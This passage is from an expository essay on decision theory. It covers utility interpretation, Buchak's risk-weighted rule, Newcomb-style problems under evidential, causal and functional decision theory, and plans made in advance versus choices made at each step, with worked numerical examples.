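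Suppose the instrument gives the walker's usual numbers, 10, 8 and 0. If the man minimizes his expected happiness, he leaves the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is above 20 percent and carries it when the chance is below 20 percent. His preferences among gambles satisfy all four vNM axioms, and the utilities −10, −8 and 0 fit them. An observer who followed the procedure for constructing a utility function would conclude that getting wet was his favorite outcome.

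Rubinstein and Salant say it would be absurd to treat this man's choices as an indication of his well-being. An economist who infers that a policy makes people better off because they would choose it must also assume that they choose what is good for them. The utility function doesn't support this assumption, because it would fit their choices equally well if the assumption were false.

Even the modest standard of Pareto efficiency, on which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, can rely on preferences that choices don't reveal. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick a or b. Both players like it best when both pick a, next best when both pick b, and least when they differ. But, like Adam in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player ever gets to choose between the two outcomes in which they match, so no choice in the game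 reveals that both prefer "both a" to "both b".

The mentalist reading doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a preference is whatever state directs a person's actions, the unhappy man may have a real preference for unhappiness. Rubinstein and Salant get a different answer because they define mental preferences as attitudes a person can have apart from any choice. A claim about someone's welfare therefore needs evidence that the state behind their choices exists and that it tracks what is good for them. For most people it probably tracks this fairly well, but their choices alone can't establish that.

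### What representation theorems leave open

Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that such a theorem shows only how one can represent an agent, so it doesn't settle the matter in the mentalist's favor. For example, one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't human. Or suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility, then swaps his beliefs and desires for Moriarty's while somehow keeping his old preferences. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, although they no longer describe what he believes or wants.

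A mentalist might answer that the theorem picks out a single probability function. Zynda (2000) showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that it does so only if one assumes the expected-utility framework. Without that assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability, if a different rule combines them with the utilities. The table gives two such redescriptions of the walker's beliefs on a day with a 20 percent chance of rain. The stretched scale in the last column is Meacham and Weisberg's example.

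| | Probability p | 1-to-10 scale: 1 + 9p | Stretched scale: 1/(1 − p) − 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible event | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rain | 0.2 | 2.8 | −0.75 |
| No rain | 0.8 | 8.2 | 3 |
| Certain event | 1 | 10 | ∞ |

On the 1-to-10 scale, the walker's beliefs in rain and no rain add up to 11, though one of them is certain to happen and certainty is only 10. These numbers break the addition law for probabilities. But every choice stays the same if the walker subtracts 1 from each belief and divides by 9 before using it as a weight. Leaving the umbrella then scores 10 × 7.2/9 = 8, the same as carrying it, so the tie at 20 percent remains. The rule has to change along with the belief numbers, because putting 8.2 and 2.8 straight into the usual formula would break the tie, with leaving scoring 82 and carrying 88.

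The 1-to-10 scale may seem no more significant than a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that the usual 0-to-1 scale is just a convention. The stretched scale is harder to dismiss as a convention, because it keeps the order of the beliefs but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda answers that only the order is real. There would then be no fact about whether the walker thinks rain is slightly or much less likely than dry weather.

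Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. People can decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would need longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that people's confidence differs far more between the first two claims than between the second two. If so, the time someone takes to decide provides evidence about their beliefs that their preferences don't.

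The assumption that the theorem's numbers describe the person fits actual people poorly. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people would drive across town to pay $40 rather than $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 rather than $2,295 for a computer. Psychologists have models that predict such behavior better than expected utility does. If one instead defines "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns, then everyone who has utilities maximizes expected utility by definition, and advising them to do it is pointless. A mentalist therefore needs psychological evidence and can't get the conclusion from a theorem, though this doesn't prove the as-if reading.

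### Thoma's defense and Beck's reply

Most philosophers of economics side with the mentalists, but the as-if reading has regained support. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends it even for people who want everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm.

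No consistent strict preference between "coffee" and "tea" fits both mornings, so a decision theorist has to rank more detailed outcomes, such as coffee on a day with no meeting, when there is time to make it and enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes toward anything so specific. Someone who wants coffee while half asleep doesn't think about whether she has a meeting. Her choices may still be consistent, so a utility function can summarize them, but her simpler desires for taste and calm explain them. Treating utility as a summary of choices lets the theory cover unreflective shoppers, and even rats and pigeons, whereas requiring utilities to be mental states would limit it to unusually thorough deliberators.

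Thoma's defense of the as-if reading is only partial. She accepts that people have desires that explain what they do, and denies only that the utilities in the model are those desires. She also concedes that theorists must describe the options in line with the agent's beliefs. This resolves the case of Sam and the wasabi, but it makes the model depend partly on the agent's psychology.

Beck replies that a preference need not be conscious or resemble an everyday desire. It could be the whole mechanism that leads Thoma to choose coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before meetings, even when part of that mechanism is idle. Thoma had anticipated this reply and argued that such a preference adds nothing to the explanation, since the weighing might lead directly to a choice without first producing a preference. Beck grants that preferences explain little about a single choice but thinks they explain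 more about large sets of choices, because a utility function rules out mechanisms that couldn't produce the whole set. If an observer sees Thoma only on days without meetings, a function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observed choice but is wrong about the mechanism.

That example works against someone who thinks utilities summarize only actual choices. It is less effective against Thoma, whose version includes the choices a person would make. She too would reject the coffee-always function, because the person in the example would choose tea before a meeting. The remaining disagreement is whether something must explain why the person would choose tea. Beck seems right that something must, but it doesn't follow that the mechanism behind the choice contains anything corresponding to the numbers in the utility function.

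They also disagree about how to describe the options. Beck quotes Thoma's proposal to include any feature that would change the agent's choice if the agent believed it was present. He says the obvious reason such a belief would matter is that the agent cares about the feature, so the proposal still relies on information about motives. A defender could reply that we can observe that a meeting changes the choice without knowing why. This is true, but the defender then can't explain which untested features are likely to matter.

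### Guiding, assessing and explaining

The right reading may depend on what the theory is used for. According to Buchak's (2009) review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez identifies three uses for decision theory: guiding a person's decision, assessing whether the person decided well, and explaining and predicting what people do. He argues that no single version of the theory serves all three.

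If utility only measures preferences, and choices reveal those preferences, the theory can guide people to some extent by requiring them to be consistent. But on Bermúdez's view it can't explain what caused a choice, and it can't be used to assess a choice in a new situation, because it doesn't restrict what someone may prefer there. If utility instead measures how good the outcomes really are, an assessor can say that a man who minimizes his happiness is choosing badly. But people can't deliberate using facts about goodness that they don't know, and such facts don't explain what they do.

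Even the list of outcomes can depend on whether a utility function is meant to predict choices or assess them. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a hypothetical disease threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance of no deaths, people tend to prefer the gamble. A theorist who wants to predict these answers has to give "200 saved" and "400 dead" different utilities, but one who wants to assess the answers would presumably insist that the two are the same outcome.

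Bermúdez concludes that decision theory can't do any of the jobs, because each depends on the others. Buchak is less convinced, because an assessor can use information that the person deciding lacks, so a theory might be good for assessing choices but no use for making them. On this view, someone can use an as-if function to predict demand and a different function to judge welfare, as long as they don't present the first as evidence for the second.

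### Evidence for the stronger reading

The easiest way to test a utility function is to see whether it predicts choices in new situations, like the friend's coin toss. The most useful situations are those where a simpler pattern would predict a different choice. One morning with a meeting might reveal much more about a coffee drinker than ten more mornings without one. A correct prediction supports the utility function but doesn't favor the mentalist much, since an as-if theorist can make the same prediction. After a wrong prediction, an observer can often make the function fit by describing the options in more detail, but doing this every time could make it fit any choices.

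Changing the agent's beliefs while keeping the outcomes fixed is a more demanding test. Dietrich and List give the example of a cat that comes to the kitchen when its owner prepares food. If the cat smells food in the living room instead, we can predict that it will go there, because it still wants to eat but now believes the food is in the living room. Suppose the walker learns that the forecaster has been doubling the chance of rain. A walker who combines beliefs with the utilities 10, 8 and 0 should now carry the umbrella only when the forecast is above 40 percent. A walker with a habit tied to the forecast would still carry it above 20 percent. Passing this test suggests that the walker's beliefs are separate from whatever else produces the choice. It doesn't show that the walker has utilities, because someone who just compares the believed chance of rain with 20 percent would pass too.

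The strongest evidence comes from the mechanism. In the expected-utility program, an engineer can move the threshold by changing the stored utility of carrying the umbrella. If the program also handles other gambles that involve the umbrella, the same edit should change those choices by the amounts the utility function implies. Forcing one choice wouldn't change the others. Beck gives the example of someone who prefers coffee to tea, and a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. Making the person take the tea doesn't change the choice between coin tosses, but changing whatever lies behind both choices can change both.

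Nobody can edit a person's desires that neatly, so with people we have to rely on less direct evidence, such as what they say about their reasons, how long they take to decide and sometimes brain measurements. Looking inside a program may be the only way to settle the question, because a large enough lookup table could give the right answers in every new situation and after every change of belief. A proof covered later, under inferring utilities from behavior, also shows that behavior alone does not identify an agent's reward function.

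## Choosing a rule to go with the utility function

Suppose an engineer writes the utilities 10, 8 and 0 into a program, so nobody has to infer them from choices. We still can't say what the program will choose. The engineer also has to decide how the program scores a prospect, what it supposes when it evaluates an act, and whether it evaluates single acts or whole policies. The last two decisions made no difference in the umbrella example, because carrying an umbrella has no connection with the weather and the walker chooses only once.

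### Scoring a prospect

A fair coin toss between an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore choose the toss over a sure 4. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule under which an agent with the same utilities can take the 4.

Her rule separates two reasons for playing safe that Rosa's choice between $35 and a coin toss for $100 couldn't distinguish. Rosa might enjoy each extra dollar less than the one before, or she might enjoy every dollar equally and hate uncertainty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, under expected utility theory her utility function has to flatten out in either case, which seems wrong if she enjoys every dollar equally.

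The difference between the rules is easiest to see if we first write expected utility as a sum of improvements, as a blog post called *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) does. Order the utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, and let Pⱼ be the probability of getting at least uⱼ. Then

EU = u₁ + P₂(u₂ − u₁) + … + Pₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The agent is sure of at least the worst outcome and has some chance of each improvement on it. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility puts each of those chances through a risk function r:

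REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the coin toss scores 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the agent takes the 4.

An agent of this kind doesn't think the coin is biased. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes an outcome's weight as depending on its own probability and on the probability of a strictly better outcome. In the coin toss, the 10 gets a weight of 0.25 and the 0 gets 0.75. If we swapped the prizes for heads and tails, the larger weight would move to the other side of the coin, but a belief that the coin favored tails would not change.

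With r(p) = p², the walker, whose utilities are 10, 8 and 0, is more cautious. If p is the chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home scores 10(1 − p)², which falls below 8 when p passes about 10.6 percent, compared with 20 percent under expected utility. If r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, the formula becomes the worst-case rule, which counts only the worst outcome. The encyclopedia's conditions on r allow this, but the blog post's don't, because they require r to be continuous and strictly increasing.

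Buchak (2014) shows in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that her rule can also fit Allais's choices, which no utility function fits under expected utility. With r(p) = p², u($0) = 0 and u($2,400) = 1, any utility for $2,500 between 1.07 and 1.18 fits both the preference for a certain $2,400 and the preference for a 33 percent chance of $2,500 over a 34 percent chance of $2,400.

A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin gives another reason to want a separate risk function. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. Rabin proved that this person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally also rejects the small bet, but accepts the large one if the prize exceeds $3,000.

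Defenders of expected utility can respond by describing the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after passing up a guaranteed $2,400 might be worse than just winning nothing, because it comes with regret. Once the outcomes include regret, Allais's choices no longer conflict with expected utility. As noted, redescribing outcomes can make the theory fit any choice, and it may require preferences over impossible options. It also works less well for Rosa if she enjoys every dollar equally, unless she actually feels something extra when she loses.

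### Elicited utilities presuppose a rule

In the procedure for constructing utilities from gambles, a middle outcome has utility q if the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this assumes the agent values gambles at their expected utility. Under Buchak's rule, the gamble has value r(q), so the middle outcome's utility is r(q) instead.

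Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure thing and a fair gamble on the best and worst outcomes. The sure thing has a utility of 0.5 if this person maximizes expected utility and 0.25 if r(p) = p². The walker's answers can likewise give two sets of numbers:

| Outcome | Value of q at indifference | Utility under expected utility | Utility if r(p) = p² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, unencumbered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
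| Dry, with umbrella | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Dry, in raincoat | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Wet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared numbers were wrong for a walker who maximizes expected utility, because they ranked the fair gamble above the raincoat. They are right for a walker with this risk function, since the fair gamble now scores 0.25 and the raincoat 0.36.

Mixing the two sets causes errors. Rosa has a utility of 0.5 for $35 if she maximizes expected utility. If an engineer puts that 0.5 into a program that uses r(p) = p², the program will keep the $35 unless the chance of winning $100 is above about 71 percent, although Rosa would gamble at anything over 50 percent. The engineer has counted her caution twice, like the adviser who adjusts an expected utility for risk.

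A single indifference can't show which rule someone uses, but further gambles can. Suppose a person is indifferent between an outcome M and a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes. They are then offered a choice between a coin toss between M and the best outcome, and a 75 percent chance of the best outcome with the worst otherwise. An expected-utility maximizer is indifferent, since both options score 0.75. For someone who weights probabilities by r(p) = p², M has utility 0.25, so the coin toss scores 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.44. The 75 percent chance scores about 0.56, so they prefer it.

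Buchak's representation theorem generalizes this kind of test. Preferences that satisfy her axioms fix a probability function, a risk function and, up to the choice of zero and unit, a utility function. The axioms weaken Savage's sure-thing principle so that part of it applies only among gambles whose outcomes put the events in the same order, from worst to best. Each event keeps the same weight within such a group, so we can infer utilities from the agent's trade-offs between outcomes. We can then infer how the weights change from the agent's preferences between gambles in different groups. As with Savage's theorem, the numbers are unique only if we assume that the agent combines them by the rule in the theorem.

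### Supposing an act

Every rule so far requires the probability of each outcome if the agent performs a given act. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a problem he named after the physicist William Newcomb, in which there is more than one candidate for that probability.

A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take just the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. Its predictions are right 99 percent of the time. Let the utilities equal the dollars:

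| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a common formula that covers the main theories:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a; x) U(o).

The sum runs over the outcomes o, and x stands for what the agent has observed. The theories disagree about "if".

Evidential decision theorists use an ordinary conditional probability. The agent considers how good the news would be if she learned that she had performed the act. If V is the utility of the outcome, the rule is

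EDT: choose the act a with the largest E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x).

Learning that she had taken one box would make the agent 99 percent sure that it was full, so one box scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Learning that she had taken both would make her 99 percent sure that it was empty, so both boxes score 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. She takes one. (She has to give each act some probability in advance, because nobody can condition on an event of probability zero.)

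Causal decision theorists object that the choice can't affect what is already in the box. On their view the agent should imagine intervening on her act and changing only what the act causes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt, do(ACT = a) stands for such an intervention, and the rule is

CDT: choose the act a with the largest E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).

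The agent needs a graph of causes and effects, G, as well as a probability function. Let p be her probability that the opaque box is full. Since intervening on her choice doesn't change p, taking one box scores 1,000,000p and taking both scores 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is. An agent who knows that she reasons like this should expect to find the opaque box empty. With p = 0.01, she expects 11,000 from taking both boxes and thinks that taking one would give her 10,000.

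Not all versions of causal decision theory use graphs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* includes a formula by David Lewis, Σ P(K)u(K & a), in which each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act. The probabilities of these hypotheses don't change with the act, so this version also recommends taking both boxes.

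Functional decision theorists, like causal ones, imagine an intervention, but on the output of the agent's decision function and not on the physical act. The rule is

FDT: choose the act a with the largest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Inside the brackets, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's own model that stands for whatever her decision function returns. The graph G now has to cover logical dependence as well as causal dependence. An accurate predictor has in effect worked out the same function, just as two calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same sum. When the agent imagines the function returning "one box", she imagines the prediction changing too, and she gets 990,000 against 11,000. (Whether this is a standard of rational choice or a design for an agent is a separate question.)

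Functional and evidential theorists agree about Newcomb's problem but can disagree elsewhere. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The cancer develops in 99 percent of people with the lesion and 1 percent of people without it. Smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. If 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers have the lesion, smoking scores 207,000 on the evidential calculation and refraining scores 794,000. On the causal and functional calculations, smoking is better by 1,000, because the lesion is not caused by smoking or by a prediction based on the agent's reasoning. Some evidential theorists avoid the recommendation to refrain by arguing that the agent already feels the urge to smoke, so acting on it gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

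Every calculation used the same utilities. In 1999, the philosopher James Joyce concluded from cases like these that decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated" (quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares) and are not competing theories of value. He supported this with a representation theorem that gives either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probability of an outcome "if" the agent acts. So if someone takes only one box, we can't conclude that they care little about an extra $1,000.

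Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem covers their theory too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If the function returns "one box", it does so as a matter of mathematics, so it is impossible for it to return "both boxes". In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from supposing something impossible. Schwarz argues that an agent who tried to keep her other mathematical beliefs while supposing it would no longer have the coherent probabilities that Joyce's theorem requires. He asks why she doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

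Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows how to work out the logical part of the graph, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It doesn't affect the numbers in Newcomb's problem, where we are told how the prediction depends on the decision. It matters a great deal when, for example, another agent's reasoning only roughly resembles one's own. Joyce's claim is therefore well supported for causal and evidential decision theory, but his theorem doesn't yet clearly extend to functional decision theory.

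### Evaluating acts or policies

An agent that chooses more than once, or that learns something before it chooses, can either rank its acts at the moment of choice or rank complete policies in advance. In ordinary cases, an agent that maximizes expected utility will choose the same acts either way. An agent that follows Buchak's rule may choose differently depending on which it ranks, even when nobody is predicting what the agent will do.

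Consider a game with two fair coins. If the first lands heads, the agent gets 10. If it lands tails, the agent can take a sure 4 or toss the second coin for 10 or 0. The scores with r(p) = p² are:

| | Take the 4 after tails | Toss again after tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In advance, over the whole game | 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5 | 0.5625 × 10 = 5.625 |
| After seeing tails | 4 | 2.5 |

The agent prefers in advance the policy of tossing again after tails, which gives a 75 percent chance of 10. After tails, it prefers to take the 4. An expected-utility maximizer prefers tossing again at both times, because its expected utility is 7.5 rather than 7 in advance, and 5 rather than 4 after tails.

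*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes four ways to handle such conflicts:

- A naive chooser solves the problem afresh at each point and, when planning, doesn't allow for a later change of mind.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will choose later and plans around that. The idea comes from the economist Robert Strotz.
- A resolute chooser updates its beliefs but carries out the plan it made earlier. The term is the philosopher Edward McClennen's.
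- An updateless chooser selects a whole policy from the standpoint it had, or would have had, before observing anything.

We can tell some of these agents apart by offering them a sure 5.6 before the first toss to give up the game. The naive agent refuses because it expects the game to be worth 5.625, but it then takes the 4 after tails, which makes the game worth only 5.5. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 4, so it accepts the 5.6. The resolute and updateless agents refuse the 5.6 and toss again after tails.

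Resolute and updateless agents can differ when the agent never made a plan. In a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveler dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Suppose dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Before the driver decides, being disposed to pay has an expected value of −$10,990, and being disposed not to pay has an expected value of −$990,000. Once in the city, the traveler gains nothing by paying the $1,000, so both causal and evidential decision theorists say that the traveler should keep the money. A resolute traveler who sincerely planned to pay will pay.

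In the counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. With utility equal to dollars, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 before the toss, and the policy of refusing is worth 0. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, the act of paying is worth −100.

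A resolute agent has no earlier plan to carry out here, so resoluteness alone gives it no reason to pay. An updateless agent pays, because it uses the policy it would have selected before the toss. An agent that follows the formula for functional decision theory also pays. An observation changes which output of the function the agent imagines varying, but the agent doesn't condition on the observation as evidential and causal agents do, so it still gives heads a weight of one half. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory that ranks policies directly, but they use acts in the paper because none of its examples depend on the difference.

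Schwarz's objection to a similar recommendation also applies here. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no chance of facing blackmail again. Functional decision theorists say this person should refuse, because blackmailers are less likely to target people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that the blackmail is already under way, so the person can no longer avoid it. Likewise, the agent in the mugging can't make the coin land heads. Schwarz grants that he can't prove his view from premises both sides accept. The arithmetic doesn't settle the dispute either, because both 4,950 and −100 are correct, the first before the coin toss and the second after it lands tails.

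The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the problem of the absent-minded driver in the 1990s. A driver is on a road with two identical exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At each exit, the driver can't remember whether he has already passed the other one. The problem involves no predictor and no surprising news.

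The driver observes the same thing at both exits, so no deterministic policy takes him to the second exit and off. Always leaving gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. He can do better by randomizing. If he continues with probability c at each exit, the policy is worth

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²,

which is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose he adopts this plan and then finds himself at an exit. On average he meets the second exit on two trips out of three and the first on every trip, so he might reasonably think it 60 percent likely that this is the first. If he now picks a new c for both exits, he scores

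0.6(4c − 3c²) + 0.4(4 − 3c) = 1.6 + 1.2c − 1.8c²,

which is highest at c = 1/3. He has learned only that he has reached an exit, which he knew would happen, and yet he wants to drop the plan. If he follows this reasoning at every exit, his trip is worth only 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry answered in 1997 that a driver at an exit controls only what he does there. Suppose he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to drop the plan. The conflict arises only if he evaluates a whole policy using his current probabilities of being at each exit.

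The scoring rule matters here too. A driver with the same utilities and r(p) = p² would plan never to leave, because that guarantees a score of 1 and every other policy scores less.

### Which answers fit together

*The entangled dimensions* treats scoring, supposition and choice over time as separate dimensions and places known decision theories on the resulting map. It says that the division isn't new, but that people often answer a question about how to score gambles with a theory about what to suppose. The map also shows how much some theories leave open. Classical causal decision theory, for example, comes with expected utility as its scoring rule, but its account of supposition doesn't determine how earlier and later choices should fit together. Causal theorists usually solve the problem again at each decision.

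One can calculate with almost any combination of risk function and decision theory. In Newcomb's problem with r(p) = p², the functional calculation gives 0.99² × 1,000,000 = 980,100 for taking one box and 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000,000 = 1,100 for taking both. On the causal calculation, taking both boxes still comes out ahead by 1,000. With a much more cautious risk function, where r(0.99) exceeds r(0.01) by less than 0.001, even a functional agent takes both boxes. If the predictor in the counterfactual mugging pays only $250 on heads, an updateless agent that maximizes expected dollars pays the $100. An updateless agent with r(p) = p² refuses, because it would pay only if the prize were more than $300.

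Some combinations of utility function and rule conflict with plausible demands on a rational agent. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that Buchak's risk function must be linear, which would reduce her rule to expected utility. His premise, the Single Choice Principle, applies when the agent makes only one real choice. If the agent should decide in advance to do something at that choice, then doing it must also be rational when the choice arrives. An agent with r(p) = p² violates this principle in the two-coin game, which has only one choice.

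A short calculation shows why every other curved risk function has the same problem. Suppose that, at the moment of choice, the agent is indifferent between a sure amount and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. Now add a chance event before the choice, so that the agent reaches the choice with probability s.

- If the agent gets the worst outcome when it doesn't reach the choice, it stays indifferent in advance only if r(sq) = r(s)r(q). A continuous r that satisfies this for all s and q must be a power of p, such as p².
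- If the agent gets the best outcome instead, the same reasoning applies to the weight on bad outcomes, R(p) = 1 − r(1 − p), so R must also be a power of p.

Only r(p) = p meets both conditions. The function p² passes when the alternative is the worst outcome but fails when the alternative is the best, as in the two-coin game.

A resolute chooser can reject Weatherson's premise. In advance, the agent was evaluating a whole game in which heads would already have brought 10, but after tails it is evaluating only what remains. On this view the two evaluations needn't match, because they concern different gambles. Weatherson says that violating the principle is inconsistent but doesn't lead to a guaranteed loss. The premise is attractive, but someone who thinks a gamble's value depends on all its branches together has already rejected it. Weatherson also uses the principle, with further assumptions,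 to support a version of causal decision theory in which a choice must still look best when the agent supposes that it will make that choice.

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived expected utility from the broader requirement that an agent treat a decision problem the same way whether it stands alone or forms part of a larger tree of choices and chance events. An agent that does this across every finite tree, and whose preferences are continuous, must rank its options by expected utility at each point where it has information. If someone thinks the rest of the tree matters, the argument gives them no reason to maximize expected utility.

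Free information creates a similar difficulty. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximizer never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing, provided that looking changes only what it knows and leaves all its options open. But in the two-coin game, a sophisticated agent with r(p) = p² would rather choose before seeing the first coin, because the policy it would commit to is worth 5.625, while the policy it would follow after seeing the coin is worth 5.5.

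Good's result can also fail for an agent that maximizes expected utility, depending on what the agent supposes when it evaluates an act. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential agent who sees the million will take both boxes, so the predictor will probably have left the million out. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this agent would pay for a blindfold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional agents never expect to lose from information either. Nielsen considers different ways of supposing acts and of learning. Under his assumptions, information never hurts exactly when the agent supposes acts in a particular causal way and learns by conditioning on what it observes. The two claims can both be true only if functional decision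 theory falls outside Nielsen's assumptions.

A solution to a puzzle about supposition can also depend on the scoring rule. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether the agent will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits in that city. Deciding on either city gives the agent a reason to prefer the other. A common solution is to toss a coin that Death can't predict. The usual proof that this is stable assumes that a random choice between two equally good options is as good as each of them. That is true under expected utility but not under Buchak's rule. With r(p) = p², a guaranteed utility of 4 is as good as a 63 percent chance of 10, but a coin toss to decide between them scores about 3.3.

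*The entangled dimensions* reports that its author hoped to find combinations that are consistent in every setting but didn't, perhaps through their own failure. Every verdict on the map therefore depends on the demands one makes and the situations one considers. Where the map marks a combination as open, the author found neither a developed theory nor a proof against it, which isn't evidence that it works. The paper also warns that its formal appendix is unverified and that AI generated much of it.

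That appendix shows that a resolute agent can't be led into a sure loss in a finite series of choices that it foresees completely, even if it doesn't maximize expected utility. Suppose a plan would leave the agent worse off in every state than refusing every offer. Any scoring rule that ranks one option above another when it is better in every state will rank refusal above that plan, so the agent never adopts it. The guarantee no longer holds if someone makes an offer that the agent didn't foresee.

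## Separating the standard for good decisions from the process that makes them

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, and people who reliably take both usually find the opaque one empty. Critics treat this as evidence that the causal rule is wrong. Many defenders accept the fact but deny that it counts against the rule. They offer the rule as a criterion of rightness, a standard for which acts are rational, rather than as a decision procedure that people should follow. Moral philosophers had earlier developed this kind of defense to answer a similar complaint about utilitarianism.

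### Utilitarians who don't calculate

Act utilitarians hold that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would do more good. Critics object that nobody could live by this. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) answers that these critics confuse an account of what makes acts right with a method for finding the right ones. In a Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, Bales (1973) gives the example of a drowning man. Someone who stops to compare the consequences of helping and not helping him has in effect chosen not to help. But a person can believe that right acts are those with the best consequences and still choose by a rule such as "help people in danger".

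Bales compares the standard to a law of physics. A person in a burning building who stopped to calculate whether a jump would be fatal would die in the flames, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless. The utilitarian standard helps people indirectly, by letting them judge their rules of thumb. Bales counts a rule as effective if accepting it leads to more right acts. (Total good done might be a better test, since one disastrous mistake can outweigh many small successes.)

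Besides taking time, aiming at a standard can make a person worse at meeting it. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, Railton (1984) describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. On a professional's advice, he learns to care about the play itself. This improves his game, and he would have dropped the new approach if it hadn't. Railton thinks people can live by a moral standard in a similar way. His example is Juan, who does things for his wife because he loves her, not because he has worked out that this does the most good. But Juan would live differently if he thought his life was morally indefensible.

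Railton extends the argument to people who might be happiest if they stopped believing that happiness is all that matters. He argues that this wouldn't refute happiness as the standard for their acts, because they would have changed their beliefs in order to meet it.

### Designing an agent for a predictor

The researcher Ben Garfinkel applies the distinction to decision theory using two labels. R_CDT is the claim that an act is rational only if it has the best expected effects. P_CDT is the procedure of always taking such acts. (Strictly, many programs could implement P_CDT, just as three programs implemented the walker's umbrella policy.) Garfinkel thinks that philosophers who discuss "CDT" usually mean R_CDT, while AI safety researchers usually mean P_CDT.

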